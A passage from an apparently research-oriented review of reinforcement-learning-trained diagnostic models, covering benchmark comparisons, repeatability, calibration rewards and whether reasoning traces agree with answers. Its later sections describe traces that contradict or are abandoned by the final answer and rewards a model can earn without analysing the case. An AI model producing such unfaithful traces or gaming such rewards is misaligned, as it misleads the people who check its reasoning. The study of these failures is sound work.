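Most of the details are right. The vehicle's speed and the shared base station match the data. The identity numbers 919 and 737 leave remainders of 19 and 17, so they don't clash. The resource blocks range from 160 to 186, and cell 919's two tilt settings of 4 and 8 degrees add up to 12. The model estimates that the phone is roughly 5 to 20 metres from the cell, while the printed coordinates give about 18 to 26 metres. This difference is harmless because the limit is 1 km.

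The model's output gives a recovered throughput of 346.52 megabits per second after the switch, but that number does not seem to appear in the printed rows, which list 515.45 for the first seconds on cell 737 and more than 1,000 after that. It also puts the switch at 10:25:37, but the rows still list cell 919 at that second and cell 737 one second later. A misprint could explain both mismatches, because the row for 10:25:37 repeats nearly all the values of the row above it. They are therefore weak evidence that the model invented a measurement.

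Two other statements in the model's output are wrong whichever row is correct. The first is that cell 737 had about ten times the throughput of cell 919, but even 346.52 is 26 times 13.23. The second, more serious error is attributing the fault to the phone staying in cell 919's "weak coverage area". Cell 919's signal measured between −78 and −82 dBm (values closer to zero are stronger), and cell 737's signal after the switch was no stronger overall, at −78 to −85 dBm. The output had also just ruled out weak coverage because the phone was so close to the antenna.

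The diagnosis still follows from the data, because throughput collapsed on one cell and recovered on the other, and no other candidate fits. But an engineer who trusted the explanation might look for a coverage problem that isn't there. The accuracy reward could not have discouraged the error in the explanation.

### Stronger rivals and the mix of test cases

The TeleLogs comparison was with open models from 2025. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) compares a trained model with much stronger ones. In each case, the results of a simulated online advertising campaign change, for instance because fewer people click on its adverts, and the model must choose among twelve explanations, one of which is chance. For some causes it must also name the affected part of the audience, such as mobile users in the United States. The model investigates by running its own database queries.

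A simulator generates each case by choosing a hidden cause and producing the data that would result. The correct answer is therefore certain, which is rarely true when experts label real incidents. The main score is the share of cases in which the model names the right cause and, where necessary, exactly the right part of the audience.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 0.159 |
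| Same, reinforcement learning only | 0.434 |
| Same, SFT only | 0.637 |
| Same, SFT then reinforcement learning | 0.757 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.283 |

This is a substantial result for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Part of the first jump comes from learning the required answer format, since a program could extract an answer from only 53% of the untrained model's outputs. The SFT examples were 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes received hints about how the hidden cause appears in the data. As with TeleLogs, the other models were only prompted, and Sun and colleagues did not train a version without reasoning.

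The lead over Claude Opus 5 also depends on the mix of cases. Sun and colleagues deliberately included many where the model has to find the affected part of the audience.

| Type of case | Cases | SFT only | SFT then reinforcement learning | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign affected | 30 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Traffic moved between groups | 21 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One attribute defines the group | 115 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
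| Two attributes define the group | 49 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Nothing wrong | 20 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Almost all of the trained model's advantage comes from the 115 cases with one attribute. If each of the five types counted equally, Claude Opus 5 would lead 0.76 to 0.73.

The last row is the most worrying for diagnosis. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to name a cause when nothing was wrong, and it did so in about half of those cases. A company whose campaigns mostly fluctuate by chance would get many false alarms. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 20 cases of this type, but the fall from 0.76 to 0.49 is large and isn't visible in the overall score.

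Small changes to the reward also decided whether reinforcement learning helped at all. In the main version, the reward was

$$r=0.65\,r_{\mathrm{attr}}+0.30\,r_{\mathrm{full}}+0.05\,r_{\mathrm{fmt}}$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{attr}}$ gives partial credit for an incomplete answer with the right cause, $r_{\mathrm{full}}$ is 1 only if the answer is fully correct, and $r_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ scores the format. Suppose the affected group is mobile users in the United States and the model names the right cause but mentions only mobile users. Its partial credit is 0.75 and its total reward is 0.54, compared with 1 for the full answer. In a version without the $r_{\mathrm{full}}$ term, the score fell from 0.637 after SFT to 0.596, and the model never found both attributes. The model also has to list its evidence, but the evidence doesn't affect the reward in either version.

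### A rival that is not a language model

*ThinkFL* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies failures in online services made of many small programs that call one another. When a request is slow or fails, a model has to find the program or machine responsible. The paper compares a 3B model, trained on past failures of an online shop, with larger models on six sets of failures from the same shop.

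Their main measure is the mean reciprocal rank. A case scores 1 if the true culprit is first on the model's list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Averaged over the six sets and expressed as a percentage, the results were:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| ThinkFL (3B, trained) | 62.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 52.9 |
| TraceRank | 42.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Plus | 28.8 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 28.6 |
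| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 24.9 |

TraceRank is an algorithm rather than a language model, and it ranks programs by how often they appear in failed requests and how they connect to one another. It scored well above the reasoning model in the table, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B. On one of the six sets it also beat ThinkFL, 76.8 to 67.1, but it scored only 6.3 on another. Without TraceRank's results, a reader might have taken the reasoning model's 24.9 to mean that the task is extremely hard. Sana and colleagues' comparison has no such reference point.

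The reasoning model also did worse than two models without special training in reasoning, Qwen-2.5-Plus and Llama3.1-70B. So skill at general reasoning did not transfer to this task, at least with the prompts Zhang, Zhai and colleagues used. The reasoning model took more than three minutes per case on average, while ThinkFL took 3.4 seconds.

In their first attempt, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues applied SFT and then GRPO, with the reciprocal rank as the reward. The 8B model's reward fell during training and its responses became shorter, while the 3B model's reward stayed at about 0.38. ThinkFL, the version that worked, trains in three stages and does not reward the outcome alone. Its reward gives smoother credit for the culprit's rank, adds a small term for the path of the investigation, and subtracts points for naming programs that the model never examined.

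ThinkFL's reasoning also differs from the traces in most of the studies above because the model can request new data at each step. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues limited the number of steps on one set of failures, most of the improvement came from allowing four steps rather than one. The extra steps let the model gather more data, so this improvement doesn't show that writing out its reasoning helps. The same caution applies to TRACE.

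ThinkFL has one advantage over the other comparisons because it was also tested on a different system. Without further training, it ranked the true cause first in 61.2% of failures in a train-ticket service with 41 programs. Two earlier methods that run a much larger language model through a series of tools did so in 44.9% and 41.3%. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that these failures were simpler than the shop's. Still, the model must have learned something more general than the shop's layout. The shuffled TeleLogs test cannot establish as much about the model it evaluated.

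### Medical comparisons

Lan and colleagues compared ClinicalGPT-R1, which received no reward during training for a diagnosis without prior thinking, with GPT-4o and with the 7B model it was trained from. The test had 3,500 patient cases, 500 from each of seven hospital departments. ClinicalGPT-R1 did better than GPT-4o in Chinese and about as well in English, and it did better than the original 7B model in both languages. The paper shows these results in charts without giving the numbers in the text.

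Neither comparison model is a reasoning model, although Lan and colleagues prompted both to reason step by step. The comparison therefore shows that a small model trained on 20,000 clinical records can match a large general one, but not that ClinicalGPT-R1 reasons better than other models trained to reason. If reasoning were its main advantage, one might also expect it to lead in both languages. Lan and colleagues found that training on Chinese examples worked better than training on English ones, so the training data may account for part of the difference.

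Bi and colleagues tested 172 open models on 326,100 medical examination questions. They did no training themselves, so no model had the advantage of being tuned on their question set, though some models' original training data may have included the questions. They report that reasoning models scored 20 to 40 percentage points higher than general-purpose ones. The ten best models were all reasoning models, led by DeepSeek-R1-70B at 81.8%.

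Nearly all of the questions (99.9%) are in Chinese, so this result may be weaker support for reasoning than it looks. The gap is much smaller on the questions from the US medical licensing examination.

| Model | Type, according to Bi and colleagues | US examination | Chinese examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | reasoning | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-14B | reasoning | 95.5 | 72.5 |
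| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | general-purpose | 95.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | general-purpose | 88.5 | 55.1 |

In English, the largest Llama model scored only half a point below the best reasoning model in this table, but in Chinese it fell 29.5 points behind. A weakness in Chinese could explain Llama's result, but not that of Qwen3-235B, which comes from a Chinese company. Bi and colleagues stopped every model after 2,048 tokens and marked unfinished answers wrong. If Qwen3-235B ran with thinking switched on, this limit may explain some of its low score. The limit may also have hurt the largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-671B, which scored 76.0% overall, behind the 70B version. Bi and colleagues did not count how many answers the limit cut off.

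The study prompted every model to reason before giving an answer letter, so it compares models with and without reasoning training rather than answers with and without a reasoning trace. Even the effect of training is hard to isolate, because the main comparisons are between model families that differ in size and training data. The DeepSeek-R1 family averaged 68.9% and the Qwen2.5 family 42.1%, but the Qwen2.5 family includes models as small as half a billion parameters. Comparing each reasoning model with the model its developer built it from, such as QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, would be more useful.

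### Frontier diagnostic systems

Most of these competing models are also well behind the best diagnostic systems of late 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announces new results for MAI-DxO that *Science* published in October. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a system that coordinates language models instead of relying on one model's answer. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts that diagnoses a patient step by step. The panel proposes diagnoses, debates them, and weighs the value of each further test against its cost.

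Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO does a task that is much closer to a doctor's work than choosing from eight causes. It starts with limited information, has to ask for the rest, and receives no list of options. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 80% of emergency cases, where doctors reached 47%. An earlier version did about as well on the journal's cases, correctly diagnosing up to 85% of them, according to *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025).

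These scores can't be compared with the 95.86% on TeleLogs because the tasks have almost nothing in common, but they do give context for claims about beating GPT-4o. They also show that a system can reach high accuracy by organising existing models, without training that rewards thinking tags. A comparison with doctors does not measure how much the panel adds to the models inside it.

The doctors' scores depended heavily on the test conditions, as untrained language models' scores do. On the difficult cases, doctors without reference materials got 22% right, and doctors with textbooks and internet search got 36%. That change alone cuts MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. 박 also relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that the doctors were generalists, while hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic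 System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

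## Repeatability, robustness and confidence

A benchmark score is the share of cases a model gets right, usually from one wording of each case. A hospital also needs to know whether the same patient would get the same diagnosis on a second run, whether the order of the notes affects the diagnosis, and which diagnoses a doctor should check. Reinforcement learning can make answers much more repeatable while leaving them sensitive to wording, and the usual accuracy reward does not depend on how accurately a model states its confidence.

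### Measuring reliability

To measure repeatability, an experimenter submits the same case twice and counts how often the answers match. They can differ because language models usually pick each token partly at random. To measure robustness, the experimenter compares the answers to two versions of a case that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as the wording or the order of the symptoms. (The shuffled TeleLogs test measured lost accuracy instead, and its majority vote mixed repeatability with accuracy.)

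Neither property makes a model right. Suppose that a patient has appendicitis, and three models each diagnose the case five times with the symptoms in one order and five times in another:

| Model | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| A | appendicitis 5 times | diverticulitis 5 times |
| B | diverticulitis 5 times | diverticulitis 5 times |
| C | appendicitis 4 times, diverticulitis once | appendicitis 4 times, diverticulitis once |

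Model B is perfectly repeatable and robust because it always gives the same wrong answer. Model C is the most accurate model but the least repeatable. If C has an 80% chance of correctly diagnosing appendicitis on each run, two runs match with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. A model that is right only 20% of the time would have the same probability of matching.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the diagnoses given with 80% confidence are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. If a model gives 60 diagnoses with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, the gap is 15 points. If it gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error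 is then $0.6\times0.15=0.09$.

If a model is right half the time and its confidence is always 50%, it has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which diagnoses to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

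### Repeatable answers that depend on wording

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured repeatability and robustness separately, before and after GRPO. They used logic problems rather than diagnostic ones. Each problem describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewords some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the statements and names, without changing the correct answer.

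Qwen3.5-9B was trained on other kinds of ordering, such as height, and tested on these lines of people. The table shows percentages for the untrained model and two training runs.

| Measure | Untrained | GRPO, main run | GRPO, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, original version | 55.6 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| Right, rewritten version | 53.3 | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| Same answer on a repeat | 64.8 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
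| Same answer to both versions | 57.3 | 73.3 | 67.3 |

The untrained model's answers were not far from random, since two coin tosses match half the time. After GRPO, the model almost always gave the same answer on repeated runs, but its answer still changed between versions in over a quarter of pairs. The gap between agreement across runs and agreement across versions grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points.

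The reward included a bonus of up to a quarter of a point for agreeing with the answers to other versions of the problem, but it had no effect because GRPO compared only answers to the same version. The bonus could therefore only change the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and normalisation cancels the size of that gap. When Jiang and Zhai put all the versions of a problem into one group, the bonus raised agreement between versions by 1.8 points with one random seed and 0.2 with the other, which is within the variation between runs.

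The model answered yes or no with thinking switched off, so these results concern GRPO and not thinking tags. The relevant comparison for reasoning is GPT-5.4, which gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning, 96.0% with low effort and 99.4% with high effort. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 with high effort got 94.0% of the original versions right and only 65.0% of the rewritten ones. Reasoning also brought back the problem of unfinished answers. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking gave the same answer to both versions in 99.9% of the pairs it finished, but in only 75.4% of all pairs if unfinished pairs count as disagreements.

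The percentages won't apply to diagnosis. The largest TeleLogs model lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on shuffled cases, so a large gap isn't inevitable. But most diagnosis systems are also trained with a reward that scores one wording at a time, and running the same wording of a case repeatedly can't show whether a different wording would change the result.

Medical models can also be sensitive to the order of answer options. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) shuffled the options in 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, changed its answer 59.1% of the time. In one example it chose B both times, although B had become a different option. The 59.1% figure may be too high, because the paper's accuracy results seem inconsistent. Rotating the options reportedly lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points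 from 47.6%, which would leave the model at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet in another of the paper's tests, accuracy averaged 45.1% over four orderings.

Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 41.9% when the model was asked to reason first, and a measure of its preference for certain answer positions doubled from 0.137 to 0.275. The 256-token limit may have cut off some answers, and the experiment tested prompting, not training.

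### Disagreement as a warning

Repeatability can still help predict which diagnoses are right. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested this with an agent that runs GLM-4.5-Air, an existing open model, on a hospital's own computers. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests, and submits one diagnosis with a written explanation. The explanation is part of the submission, so it differs from text between thinking tags.

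The main test had 551 hospital cases covering seven conditions, and the agent worked through each case five times. The researchers calculated four signals, separately for the diagnosis and for the explanation:

- the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote
- certainty of language, which falls as the share of hedging words rises
- the density of medical concepts
- consistency, or how similar in meaning the five outputs were, according to a small model that compares sentences.

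The consistency of the diagnosis best predicted whether it was correct, with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability. The written explanation was also informative, with an AUROC of 0.792 for the certainty of its language and 0.785 for its consistency. The density of medical concepts in the explanation scored 0.426, slightly worse than chance, so technical vocabulary should not be taken as a sign of a sound diagnosis.

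The researchers then removed the medical history from the simulated patient's instructions, so the patient had to invent one. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency, which had an AUROC of 0.875, also fell sharply. The other signals were less responsive, and for pneumonia, token probability and certainty of language both rose while accuracy fell.

A hospital could use consistency to decide which cases a doctor should review. With a threshold of 0.90, the agent would handle 272 cases alone and get three wrong. A doctor would review the other 279, made up of 49 of the agent's 52 errors and 230 correct diagnoses. On a harder set of published case reports from ten specialties, with a different model, the AUROC was only 0.719. The best threshold for that set let the agent handle 32.0% of cases alone, and it got about one in ten of those wrong. The best threshold also depended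 on the number of runs and the sentence-comparison model. Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one.

Some of the remaining errors were stable mistakes like model B's. In one case with high blood calcium, the agent kept diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. Others were arguably not errors. In one case, the agent used the radiology report to correctly diagnose epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel. The patient's label was diverticulitis because the hospital's coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis.

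GRPO could make disagreement between runs a less sensitive warning of error. In Jiang and Zhai's yes-or-no task, two runs that disagree always contain one right and one wrong answer, so their figures give a rough estimate of the share of errors a second run would expose. That share is about 40% for the untrained model, 17% after the main GRPO training run and 25% after the second training run. Training removed many errors, but the model repeated most of those that remained. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same happens in diagnosis.

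### A reward for calibrated confidence

A reward can also score the confidence that a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and added a penalty based on the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column below shows the average reward for a diagnosis that has a 60% chance of being right.

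| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If the true chance is $p$, the best average reward is $p^2$, so choosing the more likely diagnosis also raises the average reward.

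The accuracy term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. A calibrated answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7B model with thinking tags on general-knowledge questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

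| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. It did on the other question sets, but on the training task the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. This fall does not mean that the model had learned to give its wrong answers lower confidence. It was wrong 37% of the time, so it would have had the same calibration error if it had always claimed 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

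The Brier-trained model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty after answering. Leaving out the analysis raised its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding one to the accuracy-trained model lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore affected calibration much more than the analysis did. Every version reasoned before answering, so the experiment cannot show how the reasoning trace affects calibration.

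GRPO also limits what such a reward can teach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model learns only from confidence values it already produces. If every output in a group states 95%, the advantages are the same as with a plain accuracy reward, so training does not favour lower confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that in mathematics and coding, stated confidence clustered on a few values even after calibration training, and right and wrong answers shared those values.

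### Calibration in medical models

*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a confidence reward to GRPO with thinking tags for a 7B model that answers questions about medical images. Confidence $C$ is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. The reward adds $C$ for a right answer and subtracts $0.5C$ for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average confidence reward is $0.6C-0.4\times0.5C=0.4C$, which is highest at 100% confidence. The same is true of any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right, so this is not a proper scoring rule and it encourages overconfidence.

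On radiology questions with a fixed set of answers, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 0.658 to 0.864 and lowered calibration error from 0.341 to 0.096. Accuracy and calibration error add up to at least 0.96 before and after training, as they would if the model were nearly certain of every answer. The sum is also at least 0.96 in 23 of the 24 results the paper gives by training stage. The calibration error therefore probably fell because the model was right more often, not because it got better at judging its answers. Training a version without the confidence reward would have helped settle the question, but Du and colleagues did not do this.

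Another approach is to leave confidence out of the reward. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, trained two medical image models with GRPO and found that the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The researchers then froze the models and trained small separate networks on their internal activations to estimate the chance of a right answer, both before the model responded and after it answered. These estimates were better calibrated than stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the models' answers stayed the same.

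For written cases, *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) compares two models that label each diagnosis with low, medium or high confidence. One learned the format in a single stage and the other through a staged curriculum. On 50 cases with five runs each, wrong diagnoses labeled high confidence made up 17.4% of the single-stage model's outputs and 3.1% of the curriculum model's. The curriculum model's high-confidence diagnoses were right 82.2% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it gave the high-confidence label to only about one output in six, so some of the improvement may come from using that label less often.

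Evidence on whether reasoning itself improves calibration is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models of about 32B parameters became better calibrated as they reasoned for longer, although forcing them to keep reasoning did not reliably help. The benefit was greater in larger models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) tested small models on reasoning problems designed as traps and found that a bigger reasoning budget could raise confidence without a matching rise in accuracy.

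For medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that prompting 7B and 8B models to reason did little or nothing to improve their calibration. Confidence based on repeated samples was better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. These studies compare existing models or prompts. Training the same diagnosis model with and without a reasoning trace, and measuring calibration each time, would be much more informative.

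## Whether the written reasoning agrees with the answer

Readers who use a model's reasoning to check its diagnosis assume that the two agree. Outcome-only training does little to ensure this, because the accuracy reward depends only on the answer.

A trace is consistent when its conclusion matches the final answer. Consistency is the easiest property of a trace to measure because it requires only the finished output. Researchers have measured it mostly on puzzles, videos, persuasive images and safety tests, so the rates below show what can go wrong in diagnosis, but not how often it does.

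### Extracting two answers from one output

A program can find the answer between the answer tags, but the conclusion in the trace may appear anywhere and in any wording. Researchers therefore usually use a second language model, called a judge, to find it. In their study of training with and without thinking, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. Their prompt included five worked examples, and they asked the judge to give the answer in the trace, the answer in the answer tags, and whether the two match.

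Some of these examples show how much the verdict depends on the judging rules. In one, the trace describes a road with cracks and potholes, and the tagged answer is "potholed". Under the prompt's rules, the judge must record that the trace contains no answer, so the output counts as neither a match nor a mismatch. In another, the trace concludes that the pattern is spiral and the tagged answer is "swirly". That counts as a mismatch, although many people would use either word for the same picture. The same problem arises in judging medical answers, where diseases can overlap or have several names.

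A model acting as a judge can be very accurate when the question is simple. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether an image makes a message such as "Make coffee at home" persuasive. GPT-5 judged whether each decision followed from the written explanation. Measured against the majority vote of three people, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) was 99.6%.

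### Six kinds of mismatch

Finer distinctions are harder to make. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) divides mismatches into six types. The invented traces below show how the types differ, using a patient with sudden chest pain spreading to the back and much lower blood pressure in one arm than in the other. These findings suggest aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

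| Type | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | "The question asks for the cause of this patient's chest pain." | Aortic dissection |
| Contradictory reasoning | "The unequal pressures point to dissection. The unequal pressures rule out dissection." | Aortic dissection |
| Apparent confusion | "Pressure, arm, back, so the heart or perhaps the pain of it." | Aortic dissection |
| Reversal | "The back pain and unequal pressures show that this is dissection." | Heart attack |
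| Abandonment | "This looks like a heart attack, but a scan must rule out dissection first." | Heart attack, with no mention of a scan |
| Perfunctory reasoning | "Chest pain can be serious." | Aortic dissection |

The judge checks the types in this order and assigns the first that fits. A trace that considers a heart attack before settling on dissection counts as consistent, because weighing alternatives is a normal part of reasoning.

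Li and colleagues counted direct conflicts between the trace's conclusion and the answer, and only reversals fit that description. Abandonment is hard to judge when the answer has a fixed form, because a bare label has no room to address a concern raised in the trace. Calling a trace perfunctory is even harder, because the judge must decide whether such thin reasoning could have produced the answer.

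Santano tested the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 labelled transcripts, many of them real outputs edited to introduce a particular mismatch. Overall, its recall (the share of true cases it found) was 0.71 and its precision (the share of its findings that were right) was 0.96. Most of its errors seem to come from naming the wrong type of mismatch rather than missing it, because 94% of the transcripts it called consistent were consistent. It identified none of the five examples of contradictory reasoning. The printed TeleLogs trace has this flaw, since it rules out weak coverage and later gives a weak coverage area as the cause. Its conclusion matches the boxed answer, so comparing the two would not reveal the contradiction.

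The results depend heavily on which model is the judge. With the same prompt and transcripts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 0.63 and a precision of 0.73, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had a recall of only 0.39. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised all 15 of the clearly consistent transcripts, but with so few transcripts, a judge that wrongly flags one consistent transcript in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time.

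One flagged output shows how a false alarm might arise. A user asked gpt-oss-120b whether to approve faster drilling that would probably kill organisms near the site. In its trace, the model considered a general statement about ethics, then settled on a brief refusal, which it gave as its answer. The judge labelled this abandonment, with high confidence, because the answer left out the ethical statement, even though the answer matched the last decision in the trace.

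Across three models and several safety tests, the judge flagged between 0% and 26% of outputs. On open-ended ethical questions, the rates were 0.9%, 1.0% and 10.0%. The highest rate, 26%, was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. Santano suspects that some models produce reasoning only as a formality when the answer is a single letter, which would matter for diagnosis from a fixed list. But Gemini returned only a summary of its reasoning, so some traces may look thin because the summary left out detail.

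### Which one is right when they disagree

Li and colleagues found more mismatches between the reasoning and the answer in puzzles than in image classification. This may be partly because a classification trace that contains only "This is a photo of" and the class name can hardly contradict the answer.

When the trace and the tagged answer disagreed, the tagged answer was right much more often, as one would expect when the reward checks only the tagged answer. In these cases, both were less accurate than the model's answers overall, probably because hard questions produce both mismatches and mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that encouraging consistency could improve accuracy. It could if the traces improved, but making the answers follow the existing traces would have replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

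Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They examined Video-R1-7B, a model trained with GRPO, on MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos. A sound trace preceded a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases, while a flawed trace preceded a right one in only 2.5%. The difference may come from training, since Li and colleagues used no supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Video-R1-7B had first learned from a large set of example traces. This may have made its reasoning better than its final choice.

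These figures also allow a rough check of Wen and colleagues' argument that GRPO favours sound traces if right answers follow them more often than they follow flawed ones. Video-R1-7B answered 62.9% of the questions correctly. Combined with the two mismatch rates, this implies that the answer was right after about 77% of sound traces and 12% of flawed ones, so the condition clearly holds here. If the traces counted as sound really were, a model that always followed its trace would have scored about 79%.

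GRPO still weakened the agreement between trace and answer. Huang and colleagues took a 7B model already trained with SFT on reasoning examples and applied GRPO on 9,200 image and video questions. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the trace consistent with the answer, with human judgements of 50 outputs per benchmark in brackets. ACRE is the researchers' own method.

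| Training | MathVista | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 85.2 (88) | 82.3 (86) |
| SFT, then GRPO | 81.3 (82) | 79.7 (82) |
| SFT, then ACRE | 87.5 (90) | 82.8 (86) |

On MathVista, GRPO raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.4% while consistency fell by 3.9 points, so a model can become more accurate while its explanations become less reliable guides to its answers. The evidence for a general effect is modest. Human raters also judged fewer outputs consistent, but the drop was only three outputs on MathVista and two on MMVU.

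### Rewards for agreement

ACRE adds a bonus to the reward, based on two answers from the model. After the model has written its trace and first answer, the training program shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again from the same trace. The last column assumes that a right first answer earns 1 point and leaves out the format reward.

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Accuracy reward plus bonus |
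|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a trace correctly argues for dissection but the model picks "heart attack". If the model picks dissection from the same trace after the shuffle, the output gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 0. ACRE therefore protects some of the sound reasoning that GRPO would discourage. A right answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1.

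The shuffle also tests consistency. With the trace fixed, the SFT model kept its answer on only 31.4% of MMVU questions, the GRPO model on 49.8% and the ACRE model on 74.6%. By this measure, GRPO improved consistency. The SFT figure is low because the example traces often ended with a letter, as in "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, that letter belonged to another option, so a model that followed the trace literally would fail.

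ACRE's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than GRPO's on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks, but training took 24% longer. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues compared bonus sizes by their accuracy on MMVU itself, so that gain may be overstated.

Other groups reward agreement more directly. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen is correct. During GRPO, the model sometimes wrote reasons that supported an action and then classified it as wrong. The researchers added a reward of 1 when the reasons and the verdict agree, whether or not the verdict is right, and 0 when they don't. A separate reward covers accuracy.

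*GRPO-CARE* (2025) uses a slowly updated copy of the model to estimate how likely each trace is to lead to the correct answer. Among outputs with correct answers, it gives a bonus to those whose traces better support the answer. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO-CARE with ordinary GRPO on predicting a robot arm's path and found almost no difference. One measure of error was 188.2 with the bonus and 188.0 without it.

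A model can earn any of these rewards without analysing the case, because a trace that merely states the right answer agrees with it and makes that answer easy to choose again.

### Two other meanings of mismatch

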